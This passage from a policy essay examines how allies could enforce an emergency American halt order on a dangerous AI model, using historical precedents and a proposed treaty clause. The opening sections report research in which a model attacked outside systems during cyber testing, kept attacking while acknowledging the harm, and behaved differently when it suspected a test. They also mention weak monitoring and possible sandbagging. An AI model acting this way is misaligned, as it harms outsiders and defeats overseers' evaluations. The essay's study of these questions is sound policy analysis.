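A fuller answer came on 23 October, 87 days after the institute detected the incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the episode in simulation. Mythos 5 often continued its attack even in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. In a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of eight recent models sometimes attempted an attack on an outsider. Anthropic's newer models did so less often or never, but they were also more likely to suspect they were being tested, so the researchers could not tell whether those models were safer.

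The institute had Anthropic's cooperation and full access to the models' written reasoning. A receiving state could not count on either in an emergency. Even with both, the institute could describe within a week what Mythos 5 had done but needed three months to say much about why. A good record of what the model did would probably be enough for ministers to support a short halt, but they would need to know more about the causes before keeping a data centre closed for a year.

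Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take a model's misbehaviour seriously even if the developer objects that the model misbehaved only because it thought it was in a simulation. Their reason is that models have attacked real targets while reasoning that the situation was simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that its models showed signs of believing they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of the internal, real-world use it examined.

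In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of the American non-profit METR assessed the developer's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had intended. They tentatively agreed, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out such aims. They reviewed an internal version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

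An ally that received an edited American finding, like a reader of Anthropic's public report, would not know whether the omissions made the danger look greater or smaller. More access helps, but experts can still disagree. Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds.

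### An evidence package for the first 24 hours

British ministers asked to match an American order would need a written finding, logs of what the model did, a test their own institute could repeat, and access to the model, all by Saturday evening. Each would be hard to provide in time without a prior agreement.

The written finding should describe the danger, how soon officials expect it, how confident they are and which agencies disagree. Before the Iraq war, the public version of the main American assessment left out many of the doubts in the classified version. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would not require this finding, and the June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. Classification might also prevent American officials from sharing their best evidence, especially with the Netherlands, which is outside the Five Eyes.

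Intelligence agencies often share secret findings by writing a less secret summary of the full report. The Commerce Department could prepare such a summary before it served the order, and a few officials in each allied country could hold the clearances to read the full version. The summary should state whether its conclusions depend on anything left out. METR's terms for its November review are a useful model because they let METR disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings relied on the redacted material. If the developer challenged a British order, an English court could examine secret evidence in a closed hearing, with a security-cleared lawyer representing the developer's interests.

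Logs contain trade secrets and customers' private data, and there may be too many to read. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. It found a fourth in August while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later scan of about 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. An ally could not repeat that search in a day, so it should first receive the records that support the American finding and have the right to request a random selection of others.

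To protect confidential information, Britain's institute and Anthropic agreed after the July incident that a few researchers on each side could analyse the complete records while a larger group saw redacted copies. Governments could sign similar agreements in advance and add penalties for leaks. The false Niger documents are a good reason to send original files, with digital fingerprints that would reveal any later changes.

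A repeatable test would let the ally rely less on American officials, but one run would not be enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, an ally that ran the test ten times would still have about a 10 percent chance of seeing no unauthorised action. If the behaviour occurred in only one in 43 runs, ten runs would miss it 79 percent of the time, and the ally would need about 100 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 10 percent. Testers could do these runs in parallel with enough computing power.

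The two countries would also have to use the same test settings, because agents can appear more capable when testers let them use more computing power. Even then, finding no dangerous behaviour would prove little if the model had recognised the test and behaved differently. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge, but a positive result would be convincing because the model can't fake knowledge it lacks.

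Many countries do not have enough specialists to do this on a weekend. The French institute, as summarised by UK AISI, advises testers with limited resources to decide beforehand which results would change the decision and to start with quick tests. Institutes could keep a few testers on call and rehearse with a harmless model. The Netherlands could agree in advance to accept results from the EU or Britain. Canada's institute recommends publishing test methods but withholding details that could help someone make weapons, so the allies would need a secure way to exchange the most sensitive tests.

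The ally needs access to the model to run any test. Sending the weights to another country would create one more copy that could be stolen. British testers could instead connect to a guarded copy in Virginia, but a halt on all internal use would forbid the developer from running it for them. The American order should therefore contain an exception for approved testing. In the Friday example, the London staff also have a copy, but British officials could seize it only by using the powers they were still deciding whether to use.

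Institutes would be much better prepared for an emergency test if developers gave them access to the largest models during training. Access just before release would come too late for a model that became dangerous halfway through training. Developers could let testers examine a saved version on the developers' own machines every few weeks, so that an emergency test could focus on what had changed since the last one.

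Testing in a hurry could cause harm. The July incident happened in a government test with internet access, which was standard at the institute at the time. A team that receives a suspect model on a Saturday should run it without any outside connection, even if that makes the test less realistic.

With all this in place, London might have the written finding by midnight on Friday, the most important logs by Saturday morning and the first test results that evening. Ministers could then decide whether to issue a temporary matching order, which would keep the machines off while the institute finished the remaining test runs.

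## Why allies might refuse to match an order

British and Dutch ministers could accept the American evidence and still refuse to close a data centre. In 1982 several European governments actively opposed an American order, and Britain and France told companies on their territory to break it.

### The Siberian pipeline

The Soviet Union was building a 4,650-kilometre pipeline to bring Siberian gas to western Europe. European companies had contracts to supply 125 large turbines for it, with rotors that General Electric had designed. In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law, and President Reagan, who blamed Moscow, stopped American companies from selling equipment for the pipeline. On 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence, even for contracts they had already signed.

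In August 1982, the CIA judged in *Outlook for the Siberia-to-Western Europe Natural Gas Pipeline* that most of the main suppliers would probably obey Washington if their own governments did not intervene. But both Britain and France intervened. On 30 June the British trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, invoked the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign trade controls. On 2 August he ordered four companies not to comply with the American ban, telling the House of Lords that it was an "unacceptable extension of American extra-territorial jurisdiction" (Hansard, 1982). Three more companies received similar directions by early November (Hansard, 1993).

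France requisitioned the compressors that Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, had made for the pipeline, and on 26 August three of them left for Riga on a Soviet ship. According to Appleton's *Dresser Industries* (1984), the US Commerce Department asked for penalties two hours after the ship sailed, and by the end of the day Dresser France had lost access to all American exports. Twelve days later the department narrowed the penalty to oil and gas technology. In September and early October it obtained penalties against Italian, British and German companies too. The department also accused Dresser France of encouraging the French order. An AI developer's London subsidiary could do what Dresser France was accused of, by asking British ministers to order it to continue, and then present its defiance of the halt order as obedience to British law.

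West Germany and Italy were more cautious. The German government said it had no power to order its turbine maker to obey or disobey, but it welcomed the French decision. Italy promised that companies would honour their contracts, but assured American diplomats that it had not yet told anyone to disobey.

### The *Sensor* judgment

A Dutch court ruled on the ban in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* on 17 September 1982. A French company had ordered geophones, instruments that detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was the Dutch subsidiary of an American company and said the ban prevented it from delivering. The judge treated Sensor as Dutch because it was incorporated in the Netherlands, and ordered it to fulfil the contract.

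The judge left one opening, the "protective principle", under which a state may make rules about conduct abroad that threatens its security. Appleton reads the judgment as accepting this for American subsidiaries only when national security or the country's creditworthiness is at stake. In a formal protest that August, the European Community (1982) pointed out that the Reagan administration had relied on its foreign policy powers, not its national security ones. A halt order against a model that might kill thousands of Americans would fit the principle much better. But the protest described the principle as covering only acts that developed legal systems generally treat as crimes, and few countries punish anyone for training an AI model. Even a judge who accepted that the United States could make such a rule for conduct in Amsterdam would not have to enforce it. The Community noted that American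 courts would refuse to enforce a similar foreign rule.

### Why the United States withdrew

Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, 148 days after extending it. In an address (Reagan Library, 1982), he said the allies had agreed not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, and to tighten controls on strategic goods.

His advisers had been less confident in private. Four days earlier, according to the minutes of the National Security Council's *NSC Meeting regarding the Allied Agreement on East-West Trade and Poland-related Sanctions* (1982), Secretary of State George Shultz warned that the Soviets would finish the pipeline eventually, and that the sanctions would look like a failure if they were still in place. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger thought the new arrangement was mostly an agreement to consider an agreement, and wanted to keep some of the sanctions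 as leverage.

The ban also hurt the United States. *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (Cogswell, 1984) cites a House committee's estimate that the country had lost $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs because of controls on gas equipment for the pipeline. A separate study for Congress concluded that the dispute had damaged the alliance in the short term and had little effect on the Soviet Union.

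Britain could still use its 1980 Act in the Friday example. The Act covers foreign measures that control international trade, which would include an export control like the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. It is less clear whether the Act would cover an order to stop training. If it did, a minister could forbid an American-owned cloud provider in London from switching off the developer's machines, which would be much worse for Washington than getting no help.

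### The European blocking statute

The EU adopted its own "blocking statute" in 1996 to protect European companies from American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya, as Kneppelhout's *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) explains. The statute forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws it lists and lets them sue for losses those laws cause.

The EU's blocking statute had its main test in 2018. On 8 May, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the nuclear agreement with Iran and restore sanctions that also threatened European companies (Immenkamp 2018, *Updating the Blocking Regulation*). The EU still supported the agreement, and it added the restored sanctions to the statute's list with effect from 7 August (Soussan, Rathbone and Semeta 2018, *Cos. Caught Between Iran Sanctions And EU Blocking Statute*).

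Total, Renault, Siemens, Maersk and other European companies ended or cut back their business in Iran anyway. Clingendael's *European performance*, a study from a Dutch think tank, estimates that leaving cost European companies at least €38 billion in lost profits and deals. Many had offices and customers in the United States, and the American market was worth far more to them than the Iranian one. Conflict of Laws' *The Renaissance of the Blocking Statute* suggests that many global companies would rather pay a European fine than lose access to that market. Britain, France and Germany set up a special payment channel for trade with Iran, but it did not complete its first transaction until 2020, and by then it handled only humanitarian goods.

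European judges have sometimes enforced the policy more effectively. In 2019 a Dutch court ordered the software company Exact to keep supplying a distributor in Cuba, according to De Brauw's *Terminating contracts due to US sanctions* (2019). Exact had stopped after an American investment firm bought it. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may have to prove that obeying the listed sanctions was not its reason for ending a contract, but judges must also consider whether forcing it to continue would cost it too much.

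The difference between 1982 and 2018 matters for a halt. In 1982 Britain and France gave orders to particular companies, which had large Soviet contracts to lose if they obeyed Washington. In 2018 the EU relied on a general rule, and most companies found it cheaper to break or avoid it. If the Dutch government merely disapproved of an American halt order, an American-owned cloud provider in the Netherlands would probably still switch off the machines. To keep them running, the Dutch government or a court would have to order the provider to carry on. But the London staff have their own machines and have already decided to ignore Washington, so British ministers could defeat the halt there by doing nothing.

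### Reasons to refuse an AI halt

An ally might suspect that Washington had a commercial motive. In 1982 Lord Cockfield complained that the United States was still selling grain to the Soviet Union while expecting its allies to bear most of the burden of sanctions. The European Commission also worried about discrimination after the June 2026 order, since American organisations were freed from it first. The Friday order is easier to defend because it hurts an American developer and closes the largest site, in Virginia. Ministers would be more suspicious if it stopped a European company's model while American competitors kept training theirs.

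Allies would also worry about investment. Cockfield gave jobs as a major reason for resisting the pipeline ban. The turbine maker John Brown employed 1,700 people in a Scottish town where unemployment was close to 20 percent, and the CIA expected it to go bankrupt if it lost the Soviet contract. Data centres each employ far fewer people, but governments compete hard to attract them. In September 2025 Keir Starmer's government announced about £31 billion of planned investment in Britain by American technology companies, much of it for AI. A halt of a few days would put little of this investment at risk, but a year-long halt might persuade developers to build elsewhere.

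The hope of catching up matters most to France, whose ministers responded to the June order by promising to build French AI. That hope is a good reason for France to oppose a general pause, which would preserve the American lead, but not to oppose a halt on one American model, which would give French developers time to catch up. Still, a government with a copy of the model on its territory might be tempted to keep it, especially if it doubted the danger.

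An ally could also leave the expensive work to others. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 1966 that small members of NATO spent proportionately less on defence because the large members protected them anyway. Free riding works when the others can remove the danger by themselves. It would therefore be a serious problem for a worldwide limit on AI training, where one small country's contribution hardly matters. It is less of a problem in the Friday example. The London site could finish the model alone, so a Dutch halt would give Britain little protection.

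Developers and their investors might demand compensation. The European Convention on Human Rights protects property, and a British court could ask whether a long halt was proportionate. Some investment treaties also let foreign companies take a government to arbitration. In 2021 the German energy company RWE claimed about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over a law phasing out coal power, though it dropped the case two years later. Such claims are unlikely to stop ministers who expect a disaster within days, but officials would ask who would pay them if the model turned out to be safe.

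Governments may refuse to match a halt order because they expect others to carry on. The British Cabinet Office made this argument in September 2026 against a proposed power to shut down data centres. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that US developers and policymakers worry that slowing down alone would give China the lead. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing AI development, arguing that no single company can risk stopping alone.

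### The Greenland dispute

These doubts are harder to overcome when the allies are already quarrelling. In January 2026 Trump announced tariffs of 10 percent on eight European countries, including Britain and the Netherlands, that opposed American control of Greenland. According to Fortune's *America's NATO allies erupt in tariff fury* (2026), Starmer called the tariffs "completely wrong", and the Dutch foreign minister, David van Weel, said allies should talk to each other instead of applying pressure. Trump dropped the threat within days, after talks with NATO's secretary-general.

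The dispute probably reduced allies' willingness to help more than their ability to help. British and American officials can still exchange test results, but a British minister who closed a data centre at Trump's request would now face more criticism at home. Threatening tariffs against allies that refused to match a halt order might also provoke more refusals. But several European governments joined the American-led Pax Silica agreement only five months after the dispute, so it did not end cooperation on AI.

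### A simple model of the decision

An ally that weighed only its own expected gains and losses would join a halt if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability the ally assigns to the danger being real, and q is how much joining would reduce the chance of harm if it is. L is the ally's loss if the harm occurs, and C is what the ally gives up by joining.

Suppose the Virginia and Dutch sites have stopped, but a country outside the alliance also has a copy of the model and as much computing power as the London site. London and that country can share the remaining work. Britain thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real and would lose £200 billion if the harm occurred. Joining the halt would cost it £5 billion.

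Suppose that, if the danger is real, the chance of harm is 80 percent when both sites continue, 60 percent when only one does, and zero when both stop. The chance is lower with one site because training takes twice as long, which gives governments more time to stop it some other way. These numbers are invented, but they show how the other country's choice affects Britain's decision.

| Other country | Chance of harm if Britain refuses | Chance of harm if Britain joins | q | p × q × L | Better choice for Britain |
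|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | £12 billion | Join |
| Continues | 80% | 60% | 0.2 | £4 billion | Refuse |

In both rows, Britain has the same evidence and would lose the same amount by halting. It refuses in the second row because its halt would only delay a model that someone else will probably finish.

If the other country has the same costs and beliefs, both would gain by stopping together. Each would lose £5 billion by stopping, but the chance of harm would fall from 80 percent to zero, which is worth £16 billion to each. Each would also want to stop if it was confident that the other would. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, and the two governments could solve it with orders that take effect at the same time, as long as each could check that the other had complied.

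The prisoner's dilemma that Axios describes is harder to solve. It would arise here if a halt cost each country £14 billion. Each would still gain £2 billion if both stopped, but whatever the other did, each would do better by continuing. A promise to stop would then need to be backed by a penalty for breaking it or a payment for keeping it.

The United States could change Britain's choice in the second row by offering to pay £1.5 billion of the cost. Better evidence would also help, since Britain would join once it put the probability of danger above 12.5 percent. If Britain initially put the probability at 1 percent, it would refuse in both rows. A short order would then be useful, because ministers could learn more about the danger before they had to pay for a long halt.

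The model leaves out a lot. Ministers cannot measure p or L precisely, and they may care more about a loss that voters will notice this year than about a larger one that might never come. They might also refuse on principle to take orders from Washington, whatever the result of the calculation.

### Why allies might join anyway

Allies would probably be more willing to help in an AI emergency than they were in the pipeline dispute. European governments did not think the pipeline would harm them. The CIA found that they wanted Soviet gas to reduce their dependence on Middle Eastern oil, and that they believed trade with Moscow made Europe safer. In terms of the model, L was close to zero and C was large. By contrast, an AI model that helped someone release a dangerous virus would threaten Britain as much as the United States. The sanctions on Russia are better evidence here, because European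 governments accepted high costs once they saw a threat to themselves. But they did so after the invasion had begun, and to match a halt order they would have to act on a forecast.

Allies also depend on American chips and cloud companies, so refusing could be expensive. Companies' departure from Iran in 2018 is strong evidence that this kind of dependence gives Washington leverage. The evidence from 1982 is mixed. John Brown bought all its turbine components from General Electric, and the CIA thought American penalties could bankrupt it. But the French company Alsthom had received General Electric's drawings in 1980 and could make the rotors without further help. The London staff are in much the same position as Alsthom, since they already have the chips and the model. Washington could refuse to sell Britain more chips, but the ones in London would still work, and the staff might need them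 for only a few more months.

Finally, allies may accept a joint order even if they would reject an American one with the same effect. At the meeting in November 1982, Reagan wanted to say publicly that he would have preferred an agreement with the allies before imposing sanctions alone. Shultz reported that the talks had gone better because the allies could feel they were not negotiating under duress. In 2022, governments that had spent months preparing sanctions together adopted them within days.

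Weinberger drew a different lesson from the pipeline dispute, arguing that the allies would never have moved towards a common policy without the pain of the sanctions. He may have been right, but apart from pausing new gas contracts, the allies mostly just promised further studies. Even that agreement took nearly five months from the June order, more than three times as long as a provisional halt order would last.

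## Enforcement clauses agreed in advance

In the pipeline dispute, the United States acted first and negotiated afterwards. Governments could instead agree now on what each must do when another orders a halt. Researchers have published two draft treaties on stopping dangerous AI, but neither would require Britain to carry out an American halt order. Agreements on searching ships come closer to creating that kind of obligation.

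### Two draft treaties

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their treaty would ban work towards superintelligence, which they define as an AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. Members would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and the coalition's technical agency could pause them.

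A run as large as the one in the Friday example would be illegal in every member country from the start. Britain's own promise would require it to stop the run, whatever the Secretary of Commerce ordered. British ministers would not have to judge the danger, because the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. But a size limit does not cover a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous, and the draft does much less about copies of finished models.

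Article I contains the only general duty to help with another member's measures. Each member "assists, or does not impede, reasonable measures" that other members take to prevent superintelligence in countries outside the treaty, so a member can meet this duty by not interfering. If Britain had joined and the Netherlands had not, Britain would not have to join American sanctions against the Dutch site, but it could not forbid its companies to comply with them, as it did in the pipeline dispute. The duty does not cover measures aimed at a site in another member country.

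The draft also encourages members to help find dangerous projects in other countries but does not require it. Inside the coalition, a member can ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the United States and China both agree, the host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A member accused of breaking the treaty must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

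Each member would also have to penalise banned research under its own law. If the penalties included prison, this could create some of the matching crimes that extradition needs. In an example from the treaty's commentary, a company in one country hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third, and all three countries are responsible for stopping the work. But the draft treaty has no clauses on extradition or recognising foreign orders, and no deadline for acting on another member's halt order.

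If a member ignored its duties, the others could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, seize chips, sabotage the project or attack the site. The coalition's Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would review any such attack. The council would act only by consensus, so the United States could apparently block a finding that an American attack was unjustified. Smaller allies would have little protection if Washington abused the treaty.

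Scher and colleagues describe many of their numbers as guesses. They think the treaty would have been technically sufficient in 2025, but that better training methods could undermine it. They also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says that political will can appear suddenly after a crisis or near miss, and suggests that the United States and China start by sharing limited information.

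The older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), concentrates on each country's ability to act. It also sets a limit of 10²⁴ operations. Article IV requires every member to develop an emergency plan for halting a training run or cutting off access to a dangerous model, and to test the plan regularly. Another article sets up a hotline between national leaders. If Britain had followed this treaty, officials in London would already have practised shutting down a data centre by the time the American call came. But the treaty has no recognition or extradition clause either, and its only standard for speed is that members must be able to act "swiftly".

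### What governments and companies have promised

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either draft proposes. The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full, commits its signatories to share information and support rapid alerts about serious AI incidents. The Call sets no deadline for an alert and does not require anyone to act on one. On joint action, the signatories only recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

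Developers went slightly further and promised to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". Anthropic and OpenAI both signed. In the Friday example, however, the mechanism would work only if head office were willing to use it and it could reach the London copy.

Britain and the Netherlands are on the Dutch government's list of signatories, so the receiving states in the example have joined but the issuing state has not. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the call lacks a means of enforcement. President Macron has since suggested making acceptance of its principles a condition of market access, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This would give companies a reason to keep their promises, but it would not establish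 how a government should handle a foreign order.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposals included common tests, transparency and independent oversight, but not a way to shut a model down. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate. At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said small states should be able to cut off access to a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of buying it. That could protect Barbados from a model that others were still training abroad, but it would not stop the training.

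CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) described growing calls from AI companies in September to slow development. But a general slowdown is a different commitment from an emergency halt, and a government could support either without the other.

### Ships and the two-hour rule

Enforcing a halt order across borders raises a problem that navies have long faced. On the high seas, a ship is normally subject only to the country whose flag it flies, so a foreign navy that suspects it of carrying weapons parts usually needs that country's consent to search it. In 2003 the United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to stop such shipments. More than 100 governments have endorsed its principles, which are not legally binding, and have agreed only to "seriously consider" consenting to searches.

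The United States then negotiated binding agreements with 11 countries between 2004 and 2010. The countries include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which run three of the world's largest ship registries. Under the Liberian agreement, American officials name the ship and explain their suspicion. Liberia can search the ship itself, join an American search, allow the Americans to search alone, or refuse. If it acknowledges the request but does not answer within two hours, its silence counts as permission. The Marshall Islands has four hours to answer. Some of the other agreements require express permission.

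Deemed consent covers only the boarding and search. Liberia keeps the first right to seize the cargo and prosecute the crew. The two hours start when Liberia acknowledges the request, so an official could avoid a decision by not acknowledging it.

Governments have published little about how often they use these agreements. The best-known case is the *Light*, a ship flying the flag of Belize that American officials suspected of carrying North Korean missile technology to Myanmar in May 2011. Belize, which has one of the 11 agreements, permitted a search. The North Korean captain refused several times to let the American sailors aboard, and they did not force their way on. The ship eventually turned back. Belize's consent solved the legal problem, but the Americans still had to decide whether to use force. British officials would face the same decision if the London staff locked the doors.

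Allies with major AI data centres may be less willing than Liberia to accept a two-hour rule. Most ships on the Liberian register belong to foreign owners, so a search has little effect on Liberia. Britain and the Netherlands support the initiative but have no such agreement with the United States.

Britain has, however, given advance consent for a different purpose. In 1981 it agreed to let American officials board British private ships in the Caribbean and nearby waters, without asking each time, if they reasonably believed the ships were carrying drugs to the United States. Once the Americans had brought a ship into port, Britain had 14 days to object, and if it did, they had to release the ship. This agreement is the best precedent for an automatic halt because the foreign state acts first and Britain can reverse the action afterwards. But it covered small ships at sea, not sites on British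 soil such as a data centre in London.

A 2005 treaty on maritime security offers deemed consent to a wider group of countries. A member can agree in advance to let others search its ships if it has not replied within four hours of acknowledging a request. The treaty also makes the searching state liable for damage if its suspicions prove unfounded and the ship had done nothing to justify them. A halt agreement could use both rules. But as Scher and colleagues point out about their own precedents, an earlier treaty is evidence that governments can agree to a mechanism, not that it will work.

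### Health emergencies

An international body could also declare an AI emergency before any country acted. The World Health Organization (WHO) does this for disease under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country. A government must report a potential international emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. The WHO's director-general consults an expert committee and can then declare an emergency and recommend measures, such as screening travellers. The recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

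Countries do not have to follow the WHO's recommendations. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, the WHO advised against general travel bans, but dozens of countries restricted travel from west Africa anyway. When it declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 30 January 2020, many governments waited weeks before taking serious measures. Governments can learn from a declaration what experts believe, and ministers can use it to justify action, but it does not compel them to act.

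The process can also be slow. The WHO announced the Ebola outbreak on 23 March 2014 but declared an emergency only on 8 August, 138 days later. For COVID-19, the expert committee could not agree when it first met on 22 and 23 January, and the emergency was declared a week later. A week would be acceptable for deciding whether to extend an AI halt but too long for deciding whether to start one.

Emergencies can be hard to end as well. The WHO declared a polio emergency in May 2014 and kept renewing it for more than a decade. Polio may have justified the renewals, but a company would want stronger protection against a halt that a committee could renew indefinitely.

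### A clause for halt orders

An agreement among allies could combine the speed of the ship-boarding rules with more protection for the receiving state and the developer. It might read:

Allies could agree in advance that a state may send them a halt order only if it is stopping the same work on its own territory. The order would have to name the model, describe the danger and how soon harm could occur, and include the main evidence. Each ally would have to stop the training and internal use of the model on its territory two hours after its contact point receives the order, unless it refuses in writing and gives its reasons. The halt would end after 72 hours unless the ally confirms it. A confirmed halt would last up to 30 days, need a new decision for each renewal, and end at once if the issuing state withdraws its own order. The issuing state could not send a second order about the same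 model without new evidence, and if an ally let the halt lapse, it would have to pay the developer for the computing time lost there. The developer could challenge the halt immediately in the ally's courts, and experts from states not involved in the dispute would have to review each order within 30 days.

The condition in paragraph 1 would stop Washington from using the clause against a French company while American companies did the same work. The June 2026 order would not have qualified, because it did not clearly restrict training by Americans. If a dangerous model existed only in France, the United States could still ask France to act, but France would have to agree expressly.

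Paragraph 3 corrects the gap in the Liberian agreement by starting the time limit when the order arrives. Each country would therefore need a contact point staffed day and night. Unlike the maritime agreements, the clause would also leave enforcement to local officials. Americans may board a ship if Liberia does not reply, but no British government would let American marshals into a London data centre. If Britain did not reply, a British halt would instead have to take effect, and British officials would carry it out. Parliament would still have to give those officials the necessary powers by statute.

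In two hours, ministers could refuse an obviously bad order, but staff could also copy the model. The United States could reduce this risk by sending the order to its allies first. In the Friday example, London would receive it at 20:00, and the Secretary of Commerce would serve it in Virginia at 22:00 London time. If Britain and the Netherlands had not refused by then, work at all three sites would have to stop at the same time. This would delay the halt in Virginia by two hours.

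The 72-hour limit works as it does in the recognition law sketched earlier. The halt would start if British ministers did nothing, but it would end on Monday night unless they agreed by then to continue it.

The clause covers training and internal use because interrupting them for three days is fairly cheap. A site supplying a quarter of the computing power for a 90-day training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold would have about 8,000 H100 chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, a 72-hour halt wastes about $1.7 million of computing time. For a run ten times larger, the cost would be about $17 million. The delay could cost a developer more than this in lost sales, but the United States could easily afford to pay for the computing time if the halt was a mistake. Cutting off a model that hospitals and millions of customers already use could cost far more, so that step should require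 an ally's express consent.

Paragraph 6 uses a simple test for compensation so that nobody has to prove the danger wasn't real. The test is slightly unfair to Washington, which would have to pay if an ally let a justified halt lapse for political reasons. The allies could share the cost of longer halts, because each would have looked at the evidence and chosen to continue.

### Whether the halt should be automatic

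Supporters of automatic effect can argue that inaction would easily defeat an ordinary request. A British minister who receives an American order has many reasons to wait for more evidence, and the London machines would keep running in the meantime. Under the clause, the machines would stay off while the minister waited, and the minister would have to take responsibility for restarting a model that an ally believed was dangerous, rather than for closing a data centre.

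The clause would not stop a determined government from refusing. Britain could reject every order within two hours, just as Liberia can refuse every search. Britain would have to explain why in writing, and other allies would notice a pattern, but the London site would stay open. An agreement without a right to refuse might stop more training runs, but fewer governments would sign it.

The main objection is that the issuing state might abuse the power. Even with the condition in paragraph 1, an administration might punish a developer that had criticised it by halting the developer's work at home and abroad. It might also exaggerate a danger to gain leverage in a trade dispute. The June 2026 order is a reason for caution, since Washington acted on evidence that it did not publish and that many cybersecurity experts disputed. Under the clause, Washington would have to give each ally its main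 evidence, and it could not repeat an order after 72 hours without new evidence. MIRI's draft limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, and a halt agreement could limit each state to, say, two automatic orders a year. Further orders would need express consent.

A more cautious design would require a second country's AI institute to confirm the evidence before a halt took effect. This would make abuse harder, but the institute might need a day just to run the first tests, and in that time the London staff could move a copy elsewhere. The second opinion would be better used to decide whether to continue the halt past 72 hours.

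Another objection is democratic. The US Secretary of Commerce could close a British workplace for three days, but people in Britain cannot vote the secretary out of office. Countries already accept something similar from one another's judges under the European Arrest Warrant, but only because they share courts and human rights rules. A halt agreement would have weaker common institutions. Parliament could reduce the problem by approving each country on the list, setting the grounds for refusal and reviewing every automatic halt afterwards.

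An automatic halt is worth the risk if it is short and the issuing state applies the same halt at home. The harm from a mistaken order would be limited and mostly reversible, while a copy of the AI that leaves the country might be impossible to recover. The argument is much weaker after the first few days, when ministers have had time to examine the evidence and losses from the halt have begun to grow.

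The United States would have to accept the same rule in return. A British minister could stop a training run in Virginia for up to 72 hours unless the US government refused within two hours. American courts would not necessarily object, since in 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately, with a hearing afterwards. Congress might be harder to persuade, particularly if the first order it had to consider came from Britain and stopped the leading American model.
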